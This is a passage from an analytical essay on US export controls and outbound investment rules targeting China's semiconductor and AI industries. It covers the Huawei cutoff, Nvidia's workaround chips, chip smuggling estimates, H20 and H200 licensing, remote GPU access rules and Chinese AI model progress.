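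Rasser, a former CIA analyst, argued in *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) that the United States often hurts itself when it imposes export controls alone, because foreign competitors take the lost sales and customers have a reason to avoid American parts. He favored controlling chipmaking equipment jointly with the few countries that produce it.

Hull had experience with the more forceful method. He ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau in 2020, when it barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, whose revenue fell 29 percent in 2021. So the United States could impose its rules on foreign companies without their governments' agreement, as long as those companies needed American equipment. Rasser's objection still applies in the long run, because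 each use of this power gives foreign companies another reason to stop relying on that equipment.

Kirchberger, of Kiel University in Germany, specializes in the Chinese navy. Some of the navy's destroyers and submarines run on German-designed engines. The European Union has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but it has not reliably stopped sales of dual-use equipment such as engines.

### Money going to China

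Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, addressed the gap that Ray had described in 2017. In *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), she and Sarah Bauerle Danzman had considered how the United States might control investment going abroad. China has plenty of money, so cutting off American capital would do little by itself. They were concerned about the knowledge that can come with American investment, such as help with management, hiring and contacts, which export controls may not cover. They favored a narrow program aimed at that problem over a broad review of business with China.

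The government chose a fairly narrow program, which President Biden ordered in August 2023. The Treasury Department's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. The rules cover new factories and joint ventures as well as purchases of shares, so they apply to some of the relocation that worried Ray. No committee like CFIUS judges each deal in advance, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is legal. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 and added high-performance computing and hypersonic weapons technology.

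### What the chip controls have done

The 2022 controls initially had an obvious gap because the Commerce Department set its limit partly by how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling to China. The department closed the gap a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of the slower chips to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024. Even so, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

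Chinese companies also smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024. The figure is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Snell's 2017 argument later resurfaced in a new form. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, three years after the United States cut off Huawei's supply from TSMC. In May 2025, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent, to the benefit of Chinese competitors. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing the controls, since Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in its previous financial year.

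China could design a substitute for an Nvidia chip, but it had trouble producing the chip in large numbers without the best foreign machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. One would expect such a limit from Allen's argument about equipment.

The United States has since been inconsistent about how much to restrict. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it said it would grant them. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

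Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centers outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the government's response. Since 19 November 2026, the government has required a license for advanced AI chips meant for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

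The best Chinese open-weight models were then only some months behind the American ones, so the controls had not kept China out of the competition, though they may have slowed it down. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centers. Any such delay would not be visible before 2027.
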